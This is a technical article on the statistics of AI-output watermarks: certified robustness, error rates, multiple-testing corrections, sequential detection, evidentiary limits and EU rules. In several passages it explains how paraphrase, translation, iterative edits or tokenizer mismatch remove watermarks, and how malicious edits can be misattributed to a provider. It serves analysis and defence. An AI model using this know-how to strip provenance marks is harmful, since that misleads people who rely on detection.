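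The figure of 35 edits applies to an editor who knows which tokens are green. An editor without that knowledge will often replace a red token or choose a green substitute, and so needs more edits. *GaussMark* (2025) proves a guarantee only for random substitutions, which are easier for a detector to withstand.

Unigram's robustness comes with weaker control of false positives. Each common word is green in every text or in none, which is the most extreme form of the problem that shared phrases cause for a fixed key. The paper proves a limit on false positives, but for 200 different tokens and a target of 1%, it requires a threshold of about 45, well above the highest possible score of 14.1. The threshold of 6 comes from experiments.

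Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, extend the argument to any detector that adds up token scores between 0 and a maximum $B$. If one edit can affect at most $k$ scores, $b$ edits lower the total by at most $b \times k \times B$. The detector will still find the watermark after $b$ edits if the original total exceeds the threshold by more than that amount.

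Replacing one token can spoil two scores when the context is one token long and five when it is four tokens long, so the same margin of 35 green tokens covers only 17 replacements in the first case and 7 in the second. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues therefore describe Unigram as twice as robust as the original green-list scheme.

For a tournament watermark like SynthID-Text, the general bound can fail to certify even one token replacement. Suppose a text has 400 tokens and 30 rounds, and the average value is 0.53 instead of 0.5. This gives a $z$ of about 6.6, well above a threshold of 4, and the sum of the tokens' average values exceeds the corresponding threshold by 4.7. But the bound assumes a worst case in which a single replacement changes five positions from all 1s to all 0s, lowering the sum by 5. In practice, no replacement would lower it by nearly that much. The bound doesn't apply to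 Gumbel-max scores at all, because they have no maximum.

### Smoothing applied to words

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models*, brought randomized smoothing to text. Noise cannot be added to a word directly, so they add it to the word's embedding, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents it. They also shuffle the tokens within groups to imitate changes in word order. A trained network judges many noisy versions, and its majority vote yields two radii,

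$$r_{\text{words}} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{order}} = \lambda\,(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the share of noisy versions with the majority verdict and λ is the size of the groups. They settled on σ = 15 and λ = 200.

About 80% of the certified radii for words were above 20. Feng and colleagues equate a radius of 20 with about 44 random replacements on average. The embeddings of two tokens were 3.2 apart on average, and squared distances add up across replacements, so a direct calculation gives $(20/3.2)^2 \approx 39$. Someone who chose replacements at a distance of 4, near the upper end of the usual range, would reach that radius with only 25. The certificate covers a distance in embedding space, so the number of replaced words it covers depends on which words the editor picks.

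The radius for order measures the total distance that all tokens move, and it can be no larger than λ. Moving the first token of a 200-token text to the end shifts that token by 199 places and each of the others by one, for a total of 398, which is about twice the largest possible radius.

The method's drawbacks outweigh its benefits for anyone who needs a controlled false positive rate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fix that rate in advance because a trained network produces the verdict. The rate ranged from 0 to 5.4% across their tests. Although small edits provably won't change the detector's verdict, there is no proof that the verdict is right.

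### Paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase can change most of the tokens in a text while keeping its meaning. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues concede that the number of edits does not capture this kind of alteration. They instead measured the effect of paraphrasing on 200-token texts from LLaMA-7B, at a false positive rate of 1%. The texts were continuations of Wikipedia passages and answers to Reddit questions.

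| Rewritten by | Wikipedia, green list | Wikipedia, Unigram | Reddit, green list | Reddit, Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 56.5% | 86.6% | 32.7% | 44.2% |
| DIPPER, a paraphrasing model | 38.6% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 63.9% |
| BART, as a summarizer | 34.2% | 59.0% | 45.7% | 65.6% |

Unigram does better against all three rewriters, in line with its larger certificate. But these detection rates were measured on particular rewriters from 2023, and a different rewriter could reduce detection further. Feng and colleagues' certified detector was not clearly better than Unigram. At the same false positive rate of 3%, it caught 77.0% of sampled LLaMA-7B texts after DIPPER paraphrased them, compared with 68.7% for Unigram. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, it caught 69.8% and Unigram caught 72.5%.

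Newer rewriters have the same effect. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that detection fell when small versions of GPT-5 paraphrased texts or translated them into Chinese and back, though longer texts restored some of it. One-way translation does more damage. Wu and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because it changes essentially all tokens, so no watermark of the kind they study could survive.

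### A stricter threshold shrinks the tolerance

A detector with a lower target for false positives requires a higher score, so it tolerates less alteration. In the Unigram example, lowering the threshold to 4 would let the detector tolerate 49 replacements instead of 35. In the 30-bit example, raising the requirement from 25 matches to 27 lowers the chance that random bits pass from 1.6 in 10,000 to about 4 in a million, but it also cuts the certified radius from 0.27 to about 0.15.

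*On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off for watermarks like Tree-Ring, which hide a pattern in an image model's starting noise. The detector flags an image if the recovered pattern is within distance $T$ of the original pattern. A lower false positive rate requires a smaller $T$.

Their bound depends on how much each stage can magnify a difference. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which an alteration can magnify the difference between two pictures, and let $M$ be the corresponding factor for generating a picture and reconstructing the noise. Reconstruction is never exact, so there is also an error $e$ that remains without any alteration. The watermark survives if

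$$(1+L)\,M\,e \le T, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad L \le \frac{T}{M e} - 1 ,$$

provided the alteration is also small enough in pixel terms. In the experiments, Tree-Ring's threshold for a 1% false positive rate was 77.12. If $Me$ were 20, the bound would allow $L$ up to 2.9. A stricter threshold of 40 would allow only 1, which is the value for leaving the picture alone.

The bound is a sufficient condition, so failing it does not prove that a watermark is lost. It also assumes an ideal denoiser and a perfectly reversible generation process, assumptions that Yeh and colleagues accept may not hold in practice. The measurements are more persuasive than the bound. Cropping and some rotations moved the recovered pattern further from the original than blurring or high-quality JPEG compression did. A rotation of just 5 degrees shifted Tree-Ring's pattern, even though the pattern consists of rings.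 Several alterations left pictures within the 1% threshold but would have pushed them past a stricter one.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that the design of this family of watermarks limits their robustness, and they recommend adding the mark after generation instead. Their evidence supports the conclusion more strongly than the recommendation, since watermarks added after generation face the same trade-off between threshold and tolerance.

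### Why unlimited rewriting defeats any watermark

No certificate can be extended to every alteration that preserves quality. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) calls this a "proven ceiling" on robustness. The proof is in *Watermarks in the Sand*. It concerns *strong* watermarks, which nobody with realistic computing power could remove without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. It makes two assumptions about the person trying:

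- They can judge whether a version is still a good response to the prompt.
- They can make small random changes that keep the quality often enough, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good response to practically any other.

Someone could keep making such changes and discard any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the result is close to a random draw from all the good responses, whatever the starting version. Since nobody used the key along the way, the result doesn't depend on the key either. A detector with a low false positive rate will therefore rarely flag it, just as it rarely flags other unmarked content. Keeping the key or even the whole method secret does not prevent this.

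The first assumption becomes easier to satisfy as capable models become widely available, and judging quality is also usually easier than producing it. The second fails when a prompt has only a few good answers, but content with so little entropy can hardly carry a watermark.

None of this contradicts a certified radius, which covers only content close to the original. The long series of changes ends far outside it. The detector is certain to flag the 200-token Unigram text after any 35 edits, but a complete rewrite can keep the meaning and escape detection. The impossibility result measures an alteration by the quality of what remains, while the certificates measure it in pixels or tokens. A radius large enough to cover every faithful paraphrase would also include texts that other people wrote independently, and the detector would flag those too.

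## What a stronger guarantee costs in detection power

How much detection power a stricter threshold costs depends on the length of the text and the strength of its signal. In the one-round tournament that Delbianco and colleagues simulated, 59.5% of the tokens in higher-entropy marked texts had a value of 1, instead of 50%. The difference, 0.095, is the bias ε. Over $n$ tokens it raises the average $z$-score from 0 to $2\varepsilon\sqrt n$, while individual scores still have a standard deviation of about 1. The power is therefore roughly

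$$\Phi\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt n - z_\alpha\right),$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the threshold for a target rate α.

| Tokens | Power, target 1% | Power, target 0.0025% | Power, target 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64% | 9% | 2% |
| 400 | 93% | 40% | 17% |
| 800 | 99.9% | 91% | 73% |
| 1,600 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The middle target is the PAC threshold for an overall rate of 1%. At 400 tokens, moving to this threshold cuts detection power from 93% to 40%, and doubling the text length brings power back to 91%. Under the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content, signatories watermark free-form texts longer than 200 tokens, but at 200 tokens this detector would miss about a third of marked texts even with a 1% target. These lengths don't apply directly to Google's SynthID-Text because it has 30 rounds and collects more evidence per token.

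### How long a text has to be

The table relies on a normal approximation. Delbianco and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to derive a length that is guaranteed to be sufficient. The inequality holds for the average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. The probability that the average exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, and the same bound applies to falling short by $t$ or more.

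In unmarked text, the expected average is 1/2. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to α and solving for $t$ gives the threshold

$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

In marked text, the expected average is $1/2 + \varepsilon$. The detector misses the text only if the average falls short of this by at least ε minus the square root above. By the same inequality, the chance of a miss is at most β if

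$$\varepsilon - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} \ge \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

With a bias of 0.095, a target of 1% and at most 5% missed detections, the required length is

$$\frac{(2.146+1.731)^2}{2\times 0.095^2} \approx 830 \text{ tokens}.$$

The next table repeats the calculation for the PAC threshold and for texts in which an editor has replaced a tenth of the tokens at random. It assumes that the four preceding tokens seed each draw.

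| Target rate | Tokens replaced | Length by Hoeffding's inequality | Length by normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 830 | 440 |
| 0.0025% | 0% | 1,380 | 900 |
| 1% | 10% | 2,390 | 1,250 |
| 0.0025% | 10% | 3,950 | 2,580 |

The text lengths given by Hoeffding's inequality are sufficient but longer than necessary. The inequality holds for every distribution between 0 and 1, so its threshold for a 1% false positive rate corresponds to a $z$ of 3.03, which fair coin flips exceed only about 0.12% of the time. A detector with an exact test can use much shorter texts.

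In the formula, the target rate appears inside a logarithm, so lowering it by a factor of 400 requires only about 65% more text. The bias is squared, so halving it quadruples the length. In the lower-entropy texts from the same simulation, the bias is 0.047, and the bound for a 1% target rises from 830 tokens to about 3,400. For a provider whose model writes predictable text, low entropy is therefore a much bigger obstacle than a strict target.

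### Why a few replaced words cost so much text

Replacing a tenth of the tokens nearly triples the required length. A token keeps its signal only if it and the $h$ preceding tokens that seed its draw are all intact. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability δ, the chance of this is

$$\rho = (1-\delta)^{h+1} .$$

With δ at 10% and $h$ at 4, ρ is 59%, and the other 41% of the values become coin flips again. The average bias falls to 59% of its original size, so the required length grows by a factor of $1/0.59^2$, or about 2.9. With only one preceding token in the seed, ρ would be 81% and the text would need about 1,270 tokens instead of 2,390. Delbianco and colleagues simulated seeds of one, two and four tokens with up to 45% of tokens replaced, and the remaining share of the bias was always within one percentage point of the formula's value.

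If 59% of the values survive, the text has to be more than $1/0.59$ times as long, because the detector can't tell which values are damaged. It includes them all, and the damaged ones add noise without any signal. A factor of $1/0.59$ would be enough if the detector could discard the damaged values.

The mistake makes a watermark look about twice as tolerant of editing as it is. Suppose a text can lose its $z$-score down to a fraction $r$ of the original and still reach the required power. Editing multiplies the real score by ρ, so the true limit is where $\rho = r$. Counting only the survivors would multiply it by $\sqrt\rho$, which puts the limit at $\rho = r^2$. If δ is the true limit on replacements and δ′ the mistaken one, then

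$$1-\delta' = (1-\delta)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta' = 2\delta - \delta^2 .$$

A true limit of 20% becomes 36%. The simulation gave almost exactly these figures for texts of 4,000 tokens, with a 1% target and 95% power. At 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the simulated limits were 7.9% and 13.7%. By this formula, the ratio of the resulting limit to the true one is always $2-\delta$. A longer seed lowers the true limit, which moves the ratio slightly closer to 2 and shrinks the gap in percentage points. Delbianco and colleagues, however, write that the error grows with the length of the seed.

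All of this assumes scattered replacements. If someone instead rewrites one continuous tenth of a text, nearly 90% of the values stay intact, and about 1,030 tokens are enough. Insertions, deletions and paraphrases need separate measurements.

### The most powerful watermark

A better watermark or a better test can recover some of the lost power. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, found the limit for watermarks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Each possible reply $x$ is a fixed text, so the detector may flag it under at most a share α of keys. If the model gives this reply with probability $P(x)$, then the chance that the model gives it *and* the detector flags it can't exceed either number. Adding up all replies gives

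$$\text{highest possible power} = \sum_x \min\bigl(P(x), \alpha\bigr) .$$

Suppose a model refuses a request with the same sentence 30% of the time and otherwise gives one of 100 answers, each with probability 0.7%. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the best possible watermark that preserves these probabilities catches every answer and a thirtieth of the refusals, for a power of 71%. At a target of 0.1%, it catches a seventh of the answers and hardly any refusals, for a power of 10.1%. A watermark that changes the model's probabilities can do better, but moving five percentage points of probability between replies lowers the miss rate by at most five points.

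In the watermark that reaches the limit, the key selects the whole reply, and the detector flags only that exact reply. If a reply's probability $P(x)$ exceeds $\alpha$, the detector flags it only a fraction $\alpha/P(x)$ of the times the model gives it. This detector needs the model and the prompt, and changing a single word of the reply defeats it.

Huang and colleagues also calculated how much detection power is lost when the detector doesn't know the model. If a model has exactly 100 equally likely replies and the target is 1%, a detector that knows the model can catch all of them. In the worst case, a detector that doesn't know the model can do no better than flag a random 1% of all possible texts. The probability that this set contains none of the 100 replies is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For stricter targets, the worst case stays near this figure, which is about $1/e$. The loss shrinks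 quickly as entropy grows, and with 1,000 equally likely replies it is at most 0.004%.

### Tokens needed per unit of entropy

For long texts the question becomes how many tokens a detector needs when each carries an average entropy of $h$. (This $h$ is an amount of entropy, measured with natural logarithms, and no longer the length of the seed.) Earlier analyses of Gumbel-max and similar schemes gave lengths that grow as $1/h^2$. Huang and colleagues prove that the best possible length grows only as

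$$\frac{\ln(1/h)}{h}\,\bigl(\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln(1/\beta)\bigr),$$

if the model draws every token independently from the same distribution. When the entropy per token falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the older rate multiplies the length by 100 and the optimal rate by 20.

To see where the optimal rate comes from, suppose that at each step the model has one expected word and one rare alternative with a probability of 1%. Then 8% of 250-token texts contain no rare word. These texts are all identical, so the detector has to miss nearly all of them. Any watermark therefore needs a text long enough that the rare word has probably appeared, which takes a number of tokens proportional to 100, not to $100^2$.

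Huang and colleagues used the MarkMyWords benchmark to compare their watermark with published results for older ones. The model was Llama2-7B-chat and the target false positive rate was 2%. The table gives the average number of tokens needed for detection. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random.

| Watermark | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
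| Green list | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel-max | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Huang and colleagues | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

The green list does well at low temperatures because it distorts the model's probabilities. The comparison favors the new watermark because its detector had the model and prompt, while the others worked without them and tolerated some editing. The proof shows that a watermark exists whose detector can achieve the same rate, up to a constant factor, without the model, but it does not construct one.

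### Adapting the watermark to the model

In *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, He, Liu and colleagues (2024) optimized the watermark and the detector together, found the same minimum miss rate, and described the whole class of detectors that can reach it. In each of these designs, the random signal shared with the detector depends on the model's probabilities. Green lists and Gumbel-max instead draw their random numbers the same way however predictable the next word is.

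Their practical version, DAWA, applies the idea to each token. The key names each token with the probability the model gives it, capped at 20%, and otherwise names none. If the key names a token, the system writes it. Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The key names them 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. In the remaining half of cases it names nothing, and the system writes the first word. Each word keeps its original probability, but the first word counts as evidence only in the 20% of cases when the key names it.

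The detector has to reconstruct these draws without the original model, so it estimates the probabilities with a smaller model that has the same tokenizer. It then repeats the draws with the key and counts how often the text contains the named token. A poor estimate reduces the power but need not raise the false positive rate. With a random key, the named token matches the one in an unmarked text at most 20% of the time, whatever the estimate. If the detector scores each context only once, a threshold of 55 matches in 200 tokens therefore keeps the false positive rate below 1% on average over keys. The experiments set their thresholds from sample scores instead.

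On 200-token texts from Llama2-13B with a 1% false positive rate, DAWA caught 99.8% of news continuations and 99.7% of answers to questions. Gumbel-max caught 99.3% and 99.1%, which left DAWA little room to improve. After a language model replaced about 35% of the tokens, DAWA still caught 96.9% of the answers, compared with 88.7% for Gumbel-max, but the two were nearly equal on news, at 86.0% and 85.8%. He et al. also report a large advantage for DAWA at false positive rates down to 1 in 100,000. That test used 100,000 Wikipedia texts, so the threshold at the lowest rate depends on about one score.

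### A more efficient test for Gumbel-max

A provider can also keep its watermark and change only the test. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proposes a different score for Gumbel-max. The usual detector adds up $-\ln(1-U)$ for each token's keyed number $U$. The new one adds up

$$\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-U}},\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln(1/\alpha)}}\right)$$

and subtracts the average for unmarked text. The second term caps the score so that a single token can't decide the result.

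The new score gives more weight to unlikely words. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, an alternative with probability 1% is usually chosen only if its $U$ is about 0.99 or higher. In predictable text, almost all the evidence comes from these few unlikely words. In a 1,000-token text with a 1% target, a $U$ of 0.99 is 3.6 standard deviations above average on the old score and 5.0 on the new one.

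Lattimore proves that no test without knowledge of the model can beat the new test by more than a logarithmic factor, provided the model's probabilities at each step are independent draws from one distribution that is symmetric across tokens. He also argues that a test can't achieve this efficiency by adding up scores whose large values are as rare as those of the usual Gumbel-max or SynthID-Text scores. When a rare word has a constant probability $b$, the required text length grows roughly as $1/b$ for the new test and $1/b^2$ for the old one.

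The new test's advantage depends on how entropy is distributed across the text. If most words are certain and a share $b$ are fair coin flips, the text length needed for the new test's guarantee grows as $1/b^2$ times a logarithmic factor, which is worse than the old guarantee. A small model that identifies the uncertain words could reduce this to roughly $1/b$, and TextSeal weights its scores by entropy for the same reason. In Lattimore's brief experiments, the new test did better than the old one on artificial examples but slightly worse on real language data. So far, the result is important in theory but doesn't justify replacing the usual detector.

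### Searching many keys and tokenizers

The error rates so far apply to one test of one text. A verifier who doesn't know which key a provider used may try several and report a watermark if any key matches. The chance of at least one false positive then grows with the number of tests.

The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to an overall target of α by giving each of the $K$ tests a target of $\alpha/K$. The separate chances then add up to at most α, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction reduces detection power less than dividing by $K$ might suggest, because the target enters the calculation through a logarithm. The table uses a bias of 0.095, an overall target of 1%, 95% power and the normal approximation.

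| Tests | Target for each test | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 440 |
| 6 | 0.167% | 580 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1,130 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1,460 |

A provider that gives each of a million users a separate key could test a text against every key if the text were about 3.3 times as long as a single test requires. But each test would need a very low false-positive rate, so the p-values must be exact far out in the tail.

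Tokenizers create the same problem even with a single known key. A detector that splits text differently from the model that generated it looks up the wrong values. In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) compared six tokenizers, which split the word "watermark" into one, two or three tokens. With the wrong tokenizer, SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 100% to 0.6%, and the green list's fell from 99.6% to between 1.3% and 1.7%. The false positive rate was 1%, so almost none of either signal remained.

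A verifier who doesn't know the source could try all six tokenizers. Wang and Li tested this with five token-based watermarks and a 1% threshold for each tokenizer. The search flagged between 5.4% and 5.8% of human texts. Six independent tests would flag $1-0.99^6$, or 5.9%, so the tokenizers made largely separate errors and the Bonferroni correction is only slightly stricter than necessary. It sets the threshold for each test to 0.167%, which requires about a third more text, according to the table. The search still fails if the right tokenizer is not among the six.

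Wang and Li's own watermark, ByteMark, avoids the search. It computes its values from the bytes that encode the published text, which are the same for every model. One detector caught between 99.3% and 99.6% of marked texts from three different models at a 1% false positive rate. But all participating providers have to share a key, and a leak would expose everyone's watermark.

Searching for a watermarked passage inside a longer document also increases the number of tests. A 5,000-token document contains 4,801 stretches of 200 consecutive tokens, and a verifier who reports the highest-scoring one has in effect tested them all. Neighboring stretches overlap, so Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. A verifier can instead simulate unmarked documents by drawing random values, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold from those scores. This works for scores whose distribution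 comes from the key, as long as the simulation handles repeated contexts the same way as the test on the real document.

### Testing many documents

A school that tests 1,000 essays can use the Bonferroni correction to limit the chance of *any* false positive in the batch. With an overall limit of 5%, the target false positive rate for each essay is 0.005%, and the detector will miss many short watermarked essays. The school can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged essays that are not watermarked. This share counts as zero if no essays are flagged.

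The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The school sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most

$$\frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the permitted false discovery rate. It then flags the first $k$ essays. If the p-values are valid and independent, the false discovery rate is at most $q$.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 essays are watermarked, $q$ is 5%, and the detector catches 90% of the watermarked essays at the resulting threshold. The procedure then flags about 47 essays, about two of them unmarked. Its threshold is about 0.24%, nearly 50 times as high as Bonferroni's. If none of the essays is watermarked, every flag is a false discovery, so the chance of any flag is at most 5%.

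This guarantee suits a provider cleaning training data better than a teacher accusing students. It allows two wrong accusations among 47, and essays just inside the threshold are more likely to be wrongly flagged than the average essay on the list. If the key in use flags unmarked essays at 1.5 times the stated rate, the share of flags that are wrong rises by roughly the same factor. Correcting for dependence between p-values would not fix this, because the p-values are too small under that key.

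Testing successive versions of one document is another form of repeated testing. Delbianco and colleagues point out that it also requires a correction, and that an operator should choose the correction in advance.

### Monitoring a text as it grows

A detector may also check a text continuously while a model is writing it. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the text's length is fixed in advance. Someone who recalculates it after every token and stops at the first value below 5% will wrongly flag far more than 5% of unmarked texts.

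E-processes solve this problem. An e-value is a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the text is unmarked. By Markov's inequality, it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most α. An e-process $M_t$ is a running score that remains an e-value whenever the observer decides to stop. Ville's inequality extends the limit to the entire sequence:

$$\Pr\left[M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right] \le \alpha .$$

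The score behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. In the one-round tournament, it starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.19 after each token with value 1 and by 0.81 after each token with value 0. The two values are equally likely in unmarked text, so the expected score stays at 1, and the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. In marked text with a bias of 0.095, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.018 per token. The score takes about 255 tokens on average to reach 100, and about 585 to reach the 40,000 required for a target false-positive rate of 0.0025%. Some texts take much longer, but the test can stop as soon as the score reaches the threshold, without waiting for a length chosen in advance.

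Ville's bound covers every possible e-process and an unlimited number of tokens, so it is often stricter than a particular detector needs. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace it with a calibrated threshold. For a Gumbel-max watermark and texts of up to 700 tokens, they simulated 4,999 sequences of random values, ran the e-process on each, and recorded the highest value it reached. The 4,750th of these highest values, in increasing order, is the threshold for a 5% target. This threshold controls the chance of any false alarm within 700 tokens, by the same rank argument as in conformal calibration.

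They applied this to three detectors from *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*. The first adapts its bets to the values seen so far, the second estimates the distribution of values in marked text, and the third averages the other two. At a 5% target, Ville's threshold is 20, while the calibrated thresholds were between 9.4 and 9.9.

The experiment used continuations from OPT-1.3B, with 500 texts per text type and temperature. On human writing and unmarked model output, the calibrated thresholds gave false positive rates of 3.0% to 6.0% by the end of the text. Ville's threshold gave 1.0% to 3.2%, as low as one-fifth of the permitted rate. The results below are for marked text at temperature 0.5, where the signal is weak. Delay is the average number of tokens before detection, with a miss counted as 701.

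| Detector | Power, Ville | Power, calibrated | Delay, Ville | Delay, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bets | 93.8% | 95.0% | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| Estimated distribution | 85.4% | 88.4% | 135.1 | 111.2 |
| Average of the two | 93.6% | 94.6% | 68.7 | 57.9 |

At temperature 1, all three detectors caught every watermarked text within 50 tokens under either threshold. Calibration shortened their average delays from 7.0–8.1 tokens to 6.0–7.2 tokens.

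This calibration is safer than setting a threshold on sample text, because its reference sequences are random numbers and so it doesn't depend on assumptions about how people write. But it holds only up to the length chosen in advance. A detector that continues testing past 700 tokens needs a new threshold, whereas Ville's bound holds at any length. The benefit of calibration probably also shrinks at stricter targets. Halving the threshold lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69, which is 23% of the logarithm of 20 but only 7% of the logarithm of 40,000. A detector set to the PAC threshold would therefore need little extra text if it used Ville's bound instead.

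## What a detection report can and cannot claim

A university that receives a flagged essay usually wants to know whether the student misused AI. A watermark detector tests something narrower. Delbianco and colleagues define it as whether a text carries one provider's watermark, for a stated model version, detector version and key. To get from "the detector flagged this text" to "this person misused AI", the university needs five premises:

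1. The stated false positive rate holds for the key in use and for this kind of text.
2. Someone has counted every test and allowed for the number.
3. Watermarked texts are common enough among those tested that a flag is probably right.
4. The watermark is there because the provider's model wrote the passage in question.
5. Using the model in that way broke a rule that applied to this person.

A certificate for the false positive rate can support the premise about the key and the kind of text. Any correction for repeated tests has to start from the certified rate. The certificate provides no information about the base rate, how the watermark got into the text, or the rules.

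### From a flag to an accusation

How well a certificate supports the stated error rate depends on how the threshold was set. A PAC-valid threshold guarantees the rate for almost every key on any one population, while a calibrated threshold guarantees it only for the key in use, on content that resembles the calibration sample. In both cases, the certificate must describe the detector that produced the flag. A certificate issued before the provider changed its tokenizer, key or threshold does not apply to flags produced after the change.

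The tests are hard to count because no provider sees all of them. Suppose a teacher submits 30 unwatermarked essays to three providers' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%. That makes 90 tests, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 60%. The report on a flagged essay would still show only one test with a 1% false positive rate, and the student would learn of the other 89 only if the teacher mentioned them. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI raised a related concern about an earlier text watermark, that even a low false positive rate for individual texts is a problem when someone applies the detector to large volumes of content.

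The base rate of watermarked text depends partly on where a provider has turned its watermark on. OpenAI marks ChatGPT text by default only in the European Union, so its watermark should be much rarer in American essays than in Spanish ones. If one American essay in a thousand carries it, a flag from a detector with 95% power and a 1% false positive rate is correct about 9% of the time. With the same certified error rates, a flag on a Spanish essay would be much more likely to be correct.

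Even a correct flag shows only that the model chose many of the words. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A student who wrote an essay in Portuguese and had Claude translate it could get as high a score as one who asked Claude for the whole essay. If Claude had only corrected the grammar, it might have changed too few words for the watermark to register. The score depends on the share of words that came from the model, which can be very different from its share of the ideas. According to Fan, OpenAI also warns that its watermark cannot show how much of a text is human work and how much is AI processing.

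The harmful words in a watermarked text may also have been added by someone else. The European Commission (2026) notes that people can edit a text without removing a robust watermark, and so attribute malicious content to the provider. Inserting "not" into a 400-token reply changes at most a few scores but can reverse the meaning. Certified robustness makes this easier. The detector still flags the earlier Unigram text after any 35 replacements, including those a stranger makes to turn it defamatory.

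The last premise concerns a person and a rule, and the watermark identifies neither. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Neither could show which of two coauthors used the model. Whether that use was a breach depends on what the school, publisher or employer allowed. Calibrating on permitted essays, as Xie and colleagues do, helps answer this, but someone first has to decide what the rules permit. In 2024 OpenAI worried that detection could unfairly target non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. A flag on such a writer's text may well be correct, but treating it as proof of cheating would be unfair.

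Delbianco and colleagues point out that the applicable law, not an error guarantee, determines who bears the burden of proof in a dispute.

### What a negative result supports

The inference from "no watermark found" to "a person wrote this" is even weaker, and a false positive certificate does not support it. Someone would have to show that every AI system the writer might have used watermarks its text, and that a detector tested for each of those watermarks. They would also have to show that the text was long enough, and its wording free enough, to carry a watermark, and that editing had not removed it.

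Much AI text does not meet the requirement that the system marks its output. It may have been generated before the provider introduced its watermark, or by ChatGPT outside the EU. Luis Rijo notes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) that even within the EU, OpenAI's documents do not specify what makes ChatGPT or Codex output eligible for the mark. Anthropic warns that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings.

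If a text originally carried the mark the detector tests for, the strength of a negative result as evidence depends on the detection power for that text. For the table, we assume that half of the submitted texts carry the mark and that the detector has a false positive rate of 1%. The power figures are from OpenAI.

| Text | Detection power | Chance that an unflagged text is marked |
|---|---|---|
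| 400 tokens on psychology | 95% | 5% |
| 200 tokens on psychology | 80% | 17% |
| 400 tokens, a quarter of the words replaced by synonyms | 17% | 46% |

In the last row, the negative result barely changes the starting probability of 50%. These are probabilities that a text is *watermarked*. The probability that it is AI-generated would also have to include unmarked AI text.

Delbianco and colleagues' three-way procedure limits false exclusions, so it controls errors in one kind of negative verdict, "watermark not supported." Even that verdict does not rule out help from other AI systems.

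### What European law asks for

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI output. Providers' marking methods have to be reliable, effective, robust and compatible with other systems, but only to the extent that current technology, the cost and the type of content allow. The duty began on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2. The duty does not apply to standard editing that leaves the user's text substantially unchanged.

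Article 50(2) imposes a duty on providers and doesn't regulate what users do with marked text, so a flag cannot show that a student or journalist breached it. Other parts of the article require some organizations to label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest.

The Code of Practice of June 10, 2026, turns the general duty into specific commitments. It is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, and adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signing gives a provider a recognized way to demonstrate compliance, but it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Delbianco and colleagues. Companies that don't sign have to explain how their own methods satisfy the law.

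For most content, the Code requires at least two layers of marking. The Commission's study found that no single method met every requirement. Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to remove, and a robust watermark, though hard to remove, is easy to misuse. Freshfields, a law firm, notes an exception for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata and so needs only a watermark. Text therefore lacks the second layer that protects images against misuse of the watermark.

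Signatories must watermark free-form texts longer than 200 tokens. They also commit to:

- test reliability across lengths, subjects and expected uses;
- test robustness against word substitution, paraphrase, translation and deliberate attacks;
- make watermark detection interoperable by February 2, 2027;
- provide detection results that users can download, with a digital signature.

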